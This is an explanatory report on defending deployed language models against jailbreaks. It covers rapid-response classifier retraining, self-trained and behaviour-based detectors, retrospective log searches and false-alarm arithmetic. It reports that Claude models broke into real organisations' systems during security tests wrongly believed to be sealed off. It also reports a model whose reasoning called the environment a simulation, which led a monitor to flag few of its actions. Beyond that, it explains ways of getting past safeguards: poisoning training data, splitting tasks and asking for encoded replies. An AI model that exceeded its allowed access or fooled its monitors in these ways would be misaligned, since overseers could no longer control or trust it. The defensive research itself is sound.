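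The researchers tested five defences on GPT-4o and two smaller models, each protected by a classifier that read the user's prompt:

- Pattern rules block any prompt that matches one of a list of text patterns.
- Classifier fine-tuning continues the training of the existing input classifier on the known attacks, their variants and harmless prompts.
- The embedding method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trains a simple classifier on those numbers.
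- The few-shot method shows the input classifier the five known attacks or variants most similar to the new prompt.
- The defence prompt adds a passage to the user's prompt that reminds the model of its principles.

### What one example per strategy achieved

Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of altered attacks by a factor of more than 15.

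The classifier had therefore learned something about each strategy beyond its wording, but an attacker who changed the technique was still about 16 times as likely to succeed as one who copied it. Suppose a technique used to work half the time and each attempt is independent. Someone who copied it would now need about 500 attempts for one success, while someone who altered it would need about 31. Either attacker might give up or lose the account because of so many failures, but a patient person could make 31 attempts.

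The researchers prepared the altered attacks in advance, but a real attacker can try a prompt against the new classifier and revise it if it fails. Nasr and colleagues bypassed most of the defences they studied by adapting their attacks this way, so the factor of 15 is probably too optimistic for a determined attacker.

A language model wrote a pattern rule for each known attack and variant, with up to five tries to write one that matched the attack but not a set of harmless prompts. After one example per strategy, the rules had cut the success of similar attacks more than 15-fold, a better result than the usual objections to signatures would suggest. When the attacks were altered, the rules lost much more of their effect than fine-tuning did. Rules written for a thousand variants cover many more wordings than a single signature, but they still depend on wording.

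Much of fine-tuning's success came from the variants. Without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both test sets. With 1,000 attempts to write variants for each strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. For pattern rules and embeddings, the variants only about halved the attack success rate. Writing more variants helped more than using a more capable model to write them.

### Harmless look-alikes and false alarms

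The training set also needs harmless prompts, or the classifier could learn to flag everything. For fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues used equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, taking the harmless ones from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. All five defences made the models refuse more harmless requests, and fine-tuning caused the smallest increase. But the researchers measured this on other WildChat prompts and acknowledged that fine-tuning had probably benefited from training on the same collection.

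Ordinary requests are easy to distinguish from attacks. If every fictional scenario in the training set is an attack, the classifier may learn to flag fiction. The provider needs harmless stories to compare with attacks that use a story, and requests from genuine testers to compare with attacks that pose as security tests. Training on these look-alikes teaches the classifier to respond to what makes a prompt an attack instead of to its general style.

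Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained a classifier in a real product to reduce false alarms, rather than in response to a new jailbreak. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, described harmless uses in detail and consulted experts. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked the harmful and dual-use research it was meant to stop. The weeks this took suggest that deciding what to allow can take far longer than the 30 to 40 minutes Anthropic gave as the time needed to create a classifier.

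The provider also has to decide how many false alarms and how much extra computing it can accept. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an earlier system of safety classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic (3,800 requests per million) and increased computing costs by 23%, which limited its practical use. Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it retrained the Fable 5 classifier.

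### Keeping a detector current

Even a good classifier becomes less reliable as people change their jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this decline from February to December 2023, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

To keep the detector current, the researchers retrained it every week on its own labels. Humans labelled only the first month of data. After that, the current detector labelled each week's prompts as harmless or as jailbreaks, and the researchers trained the next version as if those labels were correct. This detector reached 99.7% recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same as a detector retrained every week on human labels. A detector that was never retrained reached 95.8%.

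Self-training works only if the detector is right about most of the new prompts. If it labels a new jailbreak as harmless, the next version learns the mistake. The risk was greater when humans labelled only the first week of data, as these recall figures at a false positive rate of 0.3% show:

| Retraining interval | Detector's own labels | Human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly | 97.3% | 99.8% |
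| Monthly | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |

Without retraining, the detector that started from one week of labels had 95.5% recall, so retraining it on its own labels every two months did not help. At a false positive rate of 1%, all three self-training schedules did worse than no retraining. But when the detector started with a month of human labels, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining in the last month of the data. A provider with a good initial training set can therefore wait longer between updates.

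These results depend on jailbreaks changing slowly, and the researchers' dataset may make them seem to change more slowly than they do. Privacy restrictions kept the researchers from testing on a provider's traffic. The harmless prompts came from real users, but about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were made by drawing at random from 76 prompts and pairing them with different harmful requests. Those 76 prompts came from a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. A popular prompt could appear many times, which gave the detector repeated chances to learn it.

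The researchers also dated each of these 76 prompts from the day its net votes peaked and ignored earlier votes. The benchmark therefore leaves out the period when only a few people used a prompt, which is part of the recognition delay. The 99.7% recall measures how well a detector keeps up with jailbreaks that are already popular, and is weak evidence about how soon it would catch a jailbreak's first user.

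### A monitor for sudden new attacks

Self-training is unreliable when a technique looks nothing like earlier ones, so Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that examines what a prompt causes a model to do. It checks only conversations in which a moderation system rated the reply harmful. A language model then separates the harmful request from the text around it. The monitor combines the surrounding text with each of ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, it classifies the text as a general-purpose jailbreak.

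This procedure automates much of the work of confirming a case. If only the original request gets a harmful answer, the prompt may be a narrow jailbreak, or the model may have failed to refuse. If the same text gets harmful answers to many unrelated requests, it is probably a general technique.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor identified 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful replies and 81.5% of all attempts. The second figure understates its performance, because some of the attempts it missed had failed against the model. But it also missed working jailbreaks when the user paired them with a mild request, when the prompt was so long that the small model produced little or no reply, and when the technique was weak or worked for only one purpose. It would therefore do little against someone who wrote a new jailbreak for each forbidden task.

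The monitor was much better than the self-trained detector at finding prompts from two automated attack methods that did not appear in the ten months of data.

| Attack method | Self-trained detector | Behaviour monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

These figures are the shares detected among prompts that produced harmful replies. The monitor missed about half of the AutoDAN attacks and a fifth of the GCG attacks, mostly because the language model failed to separate the request from the rest of the prompt when part of it was nonsense. However, a provider would not need to catch every use of a technique to recognise it. If many people used either method, a monitor with these detection rates would soon flag an example for an analyst to examine.

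Piet and colleagues thought the monitor raised too many false alarms for its output to be used to retrain a classifier automatically. They suggested using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts, who could then add confirmed cases to the detector's training set. The design assumes that the moderation system can recognise a harmful reply. If a user splits a task into harmless-looking parts, the monitor never examines those conversations.

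### Other detectors tested on unfamiliar attacks

Several newer detectors look for prompts that differ from their training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) showed why an ordinary classifier might need to do this. LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, blocked 72% of a set of plainly worded harmful requests. When the researchers disguised the same requests in three ways, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12% of them.

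AdaptiveGuard measures how far a prompt's internal representation is from those of the safe and unsafe prompts it was trained on. If the prompt is far from both, the system treats it as a possible new attack and updates a small part of itself. Yang and colleagues reported that it flagged 95.5% of unseen jailbreaks, with a precision of 96.8%. It typically needed two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack, although the slowest case took 38. LlamaGuard typically needed four.

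These results are much better than the self-trained detector's results on unfamiliar attacks, but they come from different data. Unusual prompts can also be harmless. Yang and colleagues trained AdaptiveGuard with some jailbreaks as examples of unusual input, which may help it distinguish harmful prompts from merely unusual ones. On a large public service, though, people constantly paste in code, text in rare languages and damaged files, and a detector of unusual prompts might flag many of them.

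*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a detector that stores the internal representations of known attacks and harmless prompts. It compares each new prompt with the most similar stored ones, and two language-model agents check the verdict by simulating a reply. The detector can learn a new attack without retraining, by storing one more record. The abstract gives its accuracy as 98%, but the introduction gives an average of 85%, so its performance is hard to judge.

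A few examples can greatly improve a detector that initially misses an attack. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested jailbreak detectors for models that accept both images and text, using attacks spread over several messages. The detectors failed without training examples of such attacks, but improved dramatically with 5 to 10. The test set contained only 100 samples, but the result agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that the first example helps a great deal.

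All of these systems judge one prompt or conversation at a time. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, instead look for a new method in a series of attack prompts. Their detector, Persist-3, compares the ten most recent prompts with each known attack method. It raises an alarm if, for three steps in a row, no single known method explains them well. Requiring all the known methods to fail prevents most false alarms when an attacker switches from one known method to another.

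The researchers hid one of eleven attack methods from the detector at a time. Each test series switched to the hidden method halfway through, leaving 500 prompts in which to detect it. Persist-3 detected it in 46% of the series, and an alternative detector that accumulated evidence over the whole series detected it in 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 series that used a single known method. The detectors performed worst on hidden methods that closely resembled a known one.

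Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks to measure how much these detectors would add to an existing safeguard. With the alternative detector, one safeguard intercepted 49.7% of successful attacks, up from 39.7%, assuming that the stricter review triggered by an alarm would have stopped the harmful replies.

The main obstacle to using this method on a live service is that the test series contained only attack prompts, whereas nearly all of a provider's traffic is harmless. A new jailbreak that no classifier has flagged looks like part of that harmless traffic. The method would be easier to apply to an account the provider already suspects, since most of that account's recent prompts might be attacks.

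### Corrupted training examples

Anthropic uses rapid response in its products and lists it among the protections in its 2025 safeguards report. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, identify the method as Peng and colleagues' framework and write that OpenAI has proposed similar systems that use AI agents.

Huang and colleagues also found that the framework is vulnerable because some of the text used to train the new classifier comes from attackers. An attacker who expects the provider to collect a jailbreak can add text to it that influences the model writing the variants. The jailbreak still works when the provider checks it, but some of the variants teach the classifier something false. The attacker doesn't need access to the provider's systems or its harmless training data.

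In their experiments, 18 corrupted jailbreaks were enough to affect about 1% of a training set of 6,000 prompts. Some of these attacks caused false alarms on a chosen kind of harmless request. One corrupted classifier flagged every multiple-choice question in the test, and another flagged 98% of questions about professional law. Other attacks made the classifier miss up to 96% of harmful requests containing a feature the attacker had chosen. The classifier also missed some jailbreaks that had this feature and used strategies it had been trained to detect.

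A quick repair with this kind of blind spot could add to the delay, because the provider would believe it had blocked the technique while anyone who knew the right feature could keep using it. The false alarms are easier to notice, but they might force the provider to withdraw the classifier or raise its threshold, which would let more real attacks through.

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In one, a separate language model inspected each collected jailbreak before the system generated variants. It missed 10.3% of the corrupted examples overall and 24.1% of the hardest type, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Removing only the corrupted part was difficult. Among the corrupted examples it correctly detected, the process deleted the whole text in 35% and left traces of the corruption in 56%. A provider can generate variants from another example, so discarding a suspicious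 one is probably safer than repairing it, unless it is the only one available.

The other defence was to write the variants with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. In the test on professional law, this reduced false alarms from 98% to zero. The researchers tested it only on that subject, against false-alarm attacks with fixed wording. They warned that an attacker who adapted to the defence could do considerably better, and cited other researchers who had already broken SecAlign.

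The usual check for false alarms can also miss a corrupted classifier if the provider looks only at the average across all subjects. Classifiers that had been corrupted to flag one subject flagged an average of 77.8% of harmless questions on that subject, but only 4.7% on others. Measuring false alarms separately for each subject and format would make such an attack easier to spot before deployment. Blind spots are harder to test for, because the provider doesn't know which feature the attacker chose.

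## Searching stored conversations for earlier uses

Once a provider has a detector for a new technique, it can run the detector on stored conversations. Running the best detector on every conversation may cost too much, and any single method misses some uses, so it makes sense to combine several methods, starting with the cheapest.

Suppose a provider runs a reading assistant that must not reveal the endings of detective novels. On day 90, a reader reports that the assistant names the murderer when asked to write a court report on the book's case. The provider has a working block on day 104 and searches its records on day 110.

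### The steps of a search

The provider freezes its records on day 90, as soon as it confirms the report, so with a 30-day retention window it still has everything since day 60. It also needs to preserve account records, which it will use later to link users to each other.

The search should cover all surviving records up to day 104, because people could use the technique until it was blocked that day. If the technique depends on a particular feature, the search can start on the day that feature became available. At 100,000 conversations a day, the 44 days contain 4.4 million. An analyst can first test the search on one day's records and narrow the filter if it is too broad.

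Filters that need little compute then reduce the number of conversations, say to 1%, or 44,000. No later step can recover a use that the filters drop, so the provider should set low thresholds and pass on a conversation if any filter selects it.

A stronger model reads the 44,000 conversations in full, along with a written description of the technique. It judges separately whether the user tried the technique and whether the reply revealed the ending. If it also quotes the passage each judgement is based on, a reviewer can check the result quickly.

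If the model selects 600 conversations, people could read them in 20 hours at two minutes each, whereas reading all 44,000 would take nearly 1,500 hours. The reviewers separate successful uses from failed attempts and from harmless conversations, such as a law student's request for a report on a real trial. The earliest success they confirm sets a new latest possible date for the technique's first use.

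Next, the provider examines other conversations from the accounts with confirmed uses. A reader who asked for a court report on day 75 might have learned the ending on day 62 by asking for the victim's obituary. The provider also examines accounts that share a payment card or other details with the confirmed accounts. Family members may share a card, so a match is a reason to look at an account but not evidence against its owner.

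The provider adds the obituary to its examples, updates its filters and detector, and searches the frozen records again. It can stop when a round finds no new variants. Each extra round lengthens the tracing delay for the uses it finds. If the second round ends on day 115, the provider identifies the obituary 25 days after recognition instead of 20.

The search methods need different inputs and miss different things:

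| Method | Input | Output | A typical failure in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact text matching | A phrase from the reported prompt | Every conversation that contains the phrase | Misses a request for the judge's closing remarks |
| Approximate text matching | The whole reported prompt | Conversations ranked by shared wording | Misses a translation into French |
| Embedding similarity | Known prompts, converted to numbers | Conversations ranked by closeness in meaning | Ranks harmless chats about the same novel too high |
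| Retrained classifier | The text of each conversation | A score for each conversation | Misses the obituary if all its training examples were court reports |
| Reply search | The assistant's replies | Replies that reveal an ending | Misses an ending revealed in pieces |
| Grouping by summary | Summaries of many conversations | Groups of similar conversations | Misses a technique that only two readers used |

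### Matching words

In an exact search, the provider picks a phrase from the reported prompt that rarely occurs elsewhere and looks for it in every stored conversation. The search is fast and anyone can check the result, but what it finds depends heavily on the phrase chosen.

Searches for common words can also match harmless requests. Splunk's *Detection* describes a rule that searches exported prompt logs from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, for expressions such as "act as", "ignore" and "bypass", and scores the matches by the type of manipulation they suggest. But an office worker might use one of these words to ask Copilot to ignore the blank rows in a spreadsheet. The rule is meant to find jailbreak attempts in general, whereas a provider looking for one known technique can search for a longer, rarer phrase.

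Approximate matching also finds altered copies. One method splits each text into short overlapping runs of words and counts how many runs two texts share. Another counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other. If a reader copied the reported prompt and changed only the title of the novel, most of the runs would still match.

This method suits automated attacks that send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Anthropic gave such attacks as a reason for storing conversations. Once the provider has one variation, it can find most of the others. But a paraphrase may share almost no runs with the original, and a short jailbreak inside a long pasted document makes up only a small part of the text. Comparing passages instead of whole conversations solves the second problem but requires many more comparisons.

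### Comparing meanings

Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, or lists of numbers. To compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, software commonly calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The provider computes the embedding of each known jailbreak prompt, compares it with the embeddings of the stored prompts and retrieves the closest matches. A request for the judge's closing remarks should rank high even though it shares few words with the reported prompt.

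*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses embeddings to look for unreported jailbreaks in public collections of conversations. The tool compares each user message with 666 known jailbreak prompts from public platforms, shows the closest ones and highlights any shared wording. To map whole conversations, it joins the user's messages in each one before computing an embedding. A single unusual message may barely affect a long conversation's position on the map, so a provider would do better to search message by message.

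Embeddings also reflect the subject of a text. If the reported prompt was about a particular novel, a harmless conversation about that novel could rank above a court report on a different novel. The provider can reduce this problem by searching with known examples that use the same technique on many books.

### Rescoring old text and rerunning the model

A retrained classifier rescores the stored prompt, reply or both. The threshold can be lower in a search than on the live service, because a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't block a user. If the provider kept the old scores, it can also look for conversations whose scores rose sharply after retraining. The added training examples may have caused the rise, even if the new score is still below the blocking threshold.

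A text classifier can run directly on the log if the log contains all the classifier's inputs. If those inputs include attached images or tool outputs, the provider must have stored them too.

Detectors that read the model's activations are harder to apply to stored conversations, because the provider has to run each conversation through the model again to recover the activations. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards begin with a check of this kind, and a classifier then makes the final decision about whatever the check flags.

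The provider gives the model the recorded prompt and reply as input, and the model computes activations for those words as it processes them, without having to write a new reply. If the model version and the complete input are the same as before, the activations should be almost identical to the original ones. The complete input includes any hidden instructions the product added, the results of tool calls and any reasoning the model wrote before its reply. If the provider has replaced the model, a detector trained on the old version's activations may not work on the new one's.

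Resending only the old prompt to get a new reply would be a different test, because models often give different replies to the same prompt. The assistant might refuse a request on day 110 that it answered on day 75.

Checks that read the model's activations belong late in a retrospective search, after filters that need less compute have removed most of the records. These checks come first on the live service, where they add little compute because the model already produces the activations when it answers the user. To search old records this way, the provider has to rerun the large model on each conversation.

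### Searching the replies

A provider can also search the replies, rather than the prompts, for content that the safeguards should have blocked. For the reading assistant, a model would check whether each reply reveals an ending. This could find the court reports, the obituary and techniques nobody has reported yet, because the search doesn't depend on how the reader asked.

Some of the results will not be jailbreaks, since the assistant may have answered a plain question. The reviewer needs the prompt and the rest of the conversation to find out, because a reply that names the murderer is harmless if the reader named him first.

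Jin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if OpenAI's moderation system, which labels harmful text, had flagged any of the model's replies. In one case study, a safety researcher began with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations, and narrowed it to the 399 flagged conversations held in English with GPT-4. On the map, he noticed a region of 28 conversations with a high rate of flagged replies. Some of these conversations began similarly and did not resemble the known jailbreaks.

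In the conversation he examined, the moderation system flagged the user's request in the second exchange but the model's replies only from the sixth onwards. A search that checked only the opening of each conversation would have missed the jailbreak. The 399 would also have excluded it if the moderation system had not recognised the replies as harmful, which is the main weakness of searching by reply. A user can exploit this weakness by asking for an encoded reply or by splitting a task across conversations. For example, a reader who asks about each suspect's alibi separately can work out who the murderer is without any reply naming him.

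### Grouping conversations by summary

Anthropic's Clio, described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), groups conversations without needing an example of what to look for. A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Clio converts the answers to embeddings and groups them with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, and Clio arranges the groups into broader categories for an analyst to browse.

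The choice of question would matter in a search for jailbreaks. If the summaries recorded only the subject, the court reports would end up among thousands of ordinary conversations about detective novels. The court reports would be more likely to form their own group if the model described the format the user wanted.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can sort ordinary subjects, but it doesn't show how well Clio would separate a rare jailbreak technique from harmless requests on the same subject. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. At that rate, summarising and grouping all 4.4 million conversations in the example would cost about $2,150, though long conversations or a more expensive model would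 raise the cost.

Clio normally protects privacy by discarding small groups of conversations and removing any group whose summary contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example cutoff. An ordinary run could therefore leave out a technique that people had used 30 times. For safety work, Anthropic turns off both protections and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. These searches exclude accounts with zero data retention agreements.

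Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated abuse. In one case, many accounts had used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In another, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. Staff investigated the accounts and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that several of the abuse attempts Clio found were in formats that simple text matching would have missed.

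Clio can also help find what a safety classifier has missed. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71. The most useful groups to search have high ratings but few flags. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in one group of fictional role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats the model's rating as correct, so a jailbreak that misled both the rating model and the classifiers would not stand out.

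Tamkin and colleagues cautioned that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Hierarchical summarisation is better suited to examining one account closely. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes it as a way to monitor Claude when it operates a computer.

In hierarchical summarisation, a model first summarises what the user wanted and what happened in each interaction, reducing what may be hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) to a few hundred. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and writes a report that cites representative interactions. A reviewer who sees a possible violation in the report checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

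Anthropic staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine whether the use was harmful. Sumers and colleagues did not publish a similar figure for the reports on whole accounts, which they considered harder to measure. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically covered.

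This method could detect the reader who asked about each alibi separately, because the report would combine those conversations. But a summary written before day 90 might record only that the reader had asked about a novel. The provider would need to write new summaries from the stored text, with instructions to record how the reader made the request.

### Anthropic's review of its own test records

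The largest documented search of this kind examined the behavior of Anthropic's own models in security tests, not jailbreaks by users. After OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had identified the three intrusions into real organisations' systems. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests, had wrongly believed the test environments were sealed off from the internet. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

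The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so it had gone undetected for between 85 and 114 days. After OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look, finding the incident took three days, so nearly all of the lag came before anyone searched. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. It has since extended these later reviews to most of its internal use of AI agents.

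The July search also missed an incident. In a September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records because there were so many records to search and it wanted to publish quickly. The search missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these records in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The records contained a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026.

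The January intrusion had gone undetected for at least six months. It was missing from the July results because of an error in selecting the records, so a more accurate detector run on the same 141,006 records would not have found it. A provider searching for a jailbreak could make the same mistake by overlooking one product or cloud platform.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and logs from agents working for other agents. The first stage selected 9.2 million records (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

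A simple filter was suitable for the first stage because a model that connects to an outside system often leaves an address in the record. A jailbreak may leave no such mark, so a provider would probably need to use embeddings or a classifier in the first stage, which would take more compute.

Anthropic also tested whether one of its newer monitoring systems would have caught the first three incidents. In this system, Claude Opus 4.8 reviews records after the event and a second filter checks its findings. The system flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning but kept the instructions, tool calls and results, the system flagged about 50%.

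A jailbreak could mislead a reviewing model in the same way, because the stored conversation includes the user's false explanation. But removing the explanation won't always help. In another of the incidents, the system flagged an internal research model's actions only because the model had written about the harm it caused. A provider could score each conversation with and without the explanatory text and send it to a reviewer if either score is high.

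### Searches for users' jailbreaks

No provider appears to have published the method and results of a search through customers' conversations for earlier uses of a newly recognised jailbreak technique. The closest public example is a brief statement from Anthropic, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic made the statement after Pliny the Liberator claimed in June 2026 to have got past Fable 5's safeguards.

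Anthropic said that some of the outputs Pliny had posted did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It added that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. In its statement, Anthropic did not explain how it had searched, how many conversations it had covered or whether it had looked for Pliny's methods in particular. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days, so the review could not have covered a longer period of public use.

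Later that month, Anthropic listed "retroactively analyzing patterns of misuse" among Fable 5's defences. Its account of the Amazon bypass describes the new classifier but doesn't mention running it over earlier conversations. Anthropic may have done this without disclosing it. Providers have reasons to keep such searches private. A detailed account could help attackers evade later searches, and it would remind customers that the provider can search what they write.

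Outside researchers can only search conversations that somebody has made public. Jin and colleagues noted that people attempt jailbreaks more often on the anonymous public platforms that supply these conversations than on commercial services such as ChatGPT. Their search can uncover new techniques, but it therefore can't show how often people use them on commercial services.

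## False alarms, missed uses and what an empty search shows

If a new jailbreak technique is rarely used, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand may raise far more false alarms than it finds real uses. The uses it misses are harder to count because they are among millions of conversations that nobody reads.

Suppose a provider's archive holds 100 million conversations, and in 200 of them someone used a technique the provider has just recognised. The provider doesn't know how many there are.

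### Two hundred uses in 100 million conversations

The provider first runs a detector that reads prompts. Its recall, the share of real uses it flags, is 99.7%, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags, is 0.1%. These are the figures Piet and colleagues reported for their self-trained detector. In the archive they give:

- 200 × 0.997 ≈ 199 real uses flagged
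- 99,999,800 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false alarms
- 199 / (199 + 100,000) ≈ 0.2% precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real uses

Reviewers would have to read about 500 conversations for each real use. At two minutes each, that is more than 3,300 hours of work.

The benchmark that Piet and colleagues used has one jailbreak for every five harmless prompts, compared with one for every 500,000 conversations in the archive, so the same two rates give a precision above 99% on the benchmark. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision and recall can mislead when attacks are more common in the test data than in real use, and recommends discussing false positives in relation to how common harmless cases are.

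Network security has had this problem for decades. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a system for detecting intrusions needs a very low false alarm rate as well as high recall. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors raised false alarms on about 1 in 100 harmless events, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. The false alarm rate would have to be about 2 in a million for half of the flagged conversations in the archive to be real uses.

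### Adding a detector that reads replies

The provider can run a second detector over the flagged conversations and keep only those it also flags. Suppose the second detector checks the model's replies and has 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. If its errors are independent of the prompt detector's, it keeps 95% of the 199 real uses, or about 189, and 0.1% of the 100,000 false alarms, or about 100. Precision rises to about 65%, and reviewers can read all the remaining conversations in under ten hours.

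Independence here means that the reply detector is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation that the prompt detector has flagged than one it hasn't. Detectors often aren't independent in this sense. For example, a professional tester's request to break into a company's systems looks like an attack, and so does the reply. Two detectors trained on the same few examples may also have learned the same mistaken cue.

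*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents such shared errors with a hidden factor. Each model *j* gets a score

Z<sub>j</sub> = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ<sub>j</sub>

and makes an error when the score falls below a threshold. *U* is common to all the models, ξ<sub>j</sub> is noise that affects only model *j*, and both follow a standard normal distribution. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and at ρ = 1 models with the same threshold make identical errors. In the archive, *U* stands for whatever makes a harmless conversation look like an attack to any detector. With each detector's false positive rate held at 0.1%, the formula gives these results:

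| Correlation ρ | False alarms left after both detectors | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 65% |
| 0.2 | about 700 | 22% |
| 0.5 | about 5,400 | 3% |
| 0.8 | about 26,000 | 0.7% |

About 190 real uses remain in every row. A modest correlation undoes most of the gain, although 5,400 false alarms is still far fewer than 100,000.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. That study could not distinguish same-family models from the rest, so buying the reply detector from another company may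 help less than hoped. Neither paper tested jailbreak detectors.

The provider can measure the overlap by running the reply detector on 1,000 conversations that reviewers have confirmed as false alarms from the prompt detector. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the reply detector would flag about one of the 1,000. Fifty or more flags would suggest a correlation near 0.5.

Requiring both detectors to agree also discards real uses. Anthropic applies such a filter to the output of the system that monitors its models' work inside the company. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also removed most of the true positives. If a filter cut the archive's false alarms by the same factor and kept only 40% of the 200 real uses, reviewers would have about 540 false alarms to read and would never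 see 120 of the real uses.

Keeping conversations that either detector flags avoids this loss, but the detectors' shared errors limit the benefit here too. The behaviour monitor that Piet and colleagues built caught only 75% of the successful jailbreaks that their self-trained detector had missed, well below its overall rate. Adding the monitor raised recall from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. In the archive, the same change would add 100,000 false alarms and find, on average, less than one more use.

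### Recall on uses that nobody has seen

The 99.7% is the least certain number in this calculation, because a provider measures recall on examples that somebody has already noticed. These examples are likely to be recent, polished and close to the version in the first report. The earliest users were still working out the technique, so their prompts may be cruder or use wording that later users dropped.

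If 120 of the 200 uses resemble the known examples and the other 80 are early forms, of which the detector flags only 30%, it would find about 120 of the first group and 24 of the second. Its true recall would be 72%, but its recall measured on the known examples would still be 99.7%. The gap could be wider. At the 10% and 14% rates the self-trained detector reached on unfamiliar attack methods, it would find only 20 to 28 of the 200 uses.

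A handful of examples can't support a recall figure like 99.7%. If a detector flags all of 20 known uses, the 95% lower bound on its recall is only 86%, because a detector with 86% recall would flag all 20 about one time in twenty. Showing recall of at least 99.7% with the same confidence would take about 1,000 independent examples without a miss. A thousand variants that a model wrote from one original are not independent, since they share whatever the original had in common with the training set.

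A better test uses examples held out of the detector's training. The provider can train on recent examples and test on the oldest confirmed ones, or leave out one form of the technique and see whether the detector still finds it. It can also ask people who haven't read the known prompts to write rough first attempts, then hide these in a copy of the archive. This last test depends on how well they guess what early users wrote, but it is a better measure of whether the detector would find early uses than a test on copies of the reported prompt.

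### Reading a random sample of the rest

The obvious way to look for missed uses is to read some of the conversations that the detector did not flag. If reviewers read 3,000 at random and find no use, the 95% upper bound on the share of missed uses, *p*, comes from

(1 − p)<sup>3000</sup> = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 0.1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the sample size. The archive has about 99.9 million unflagged conversations, so a clean sample still allows some 100,000 missed uses.

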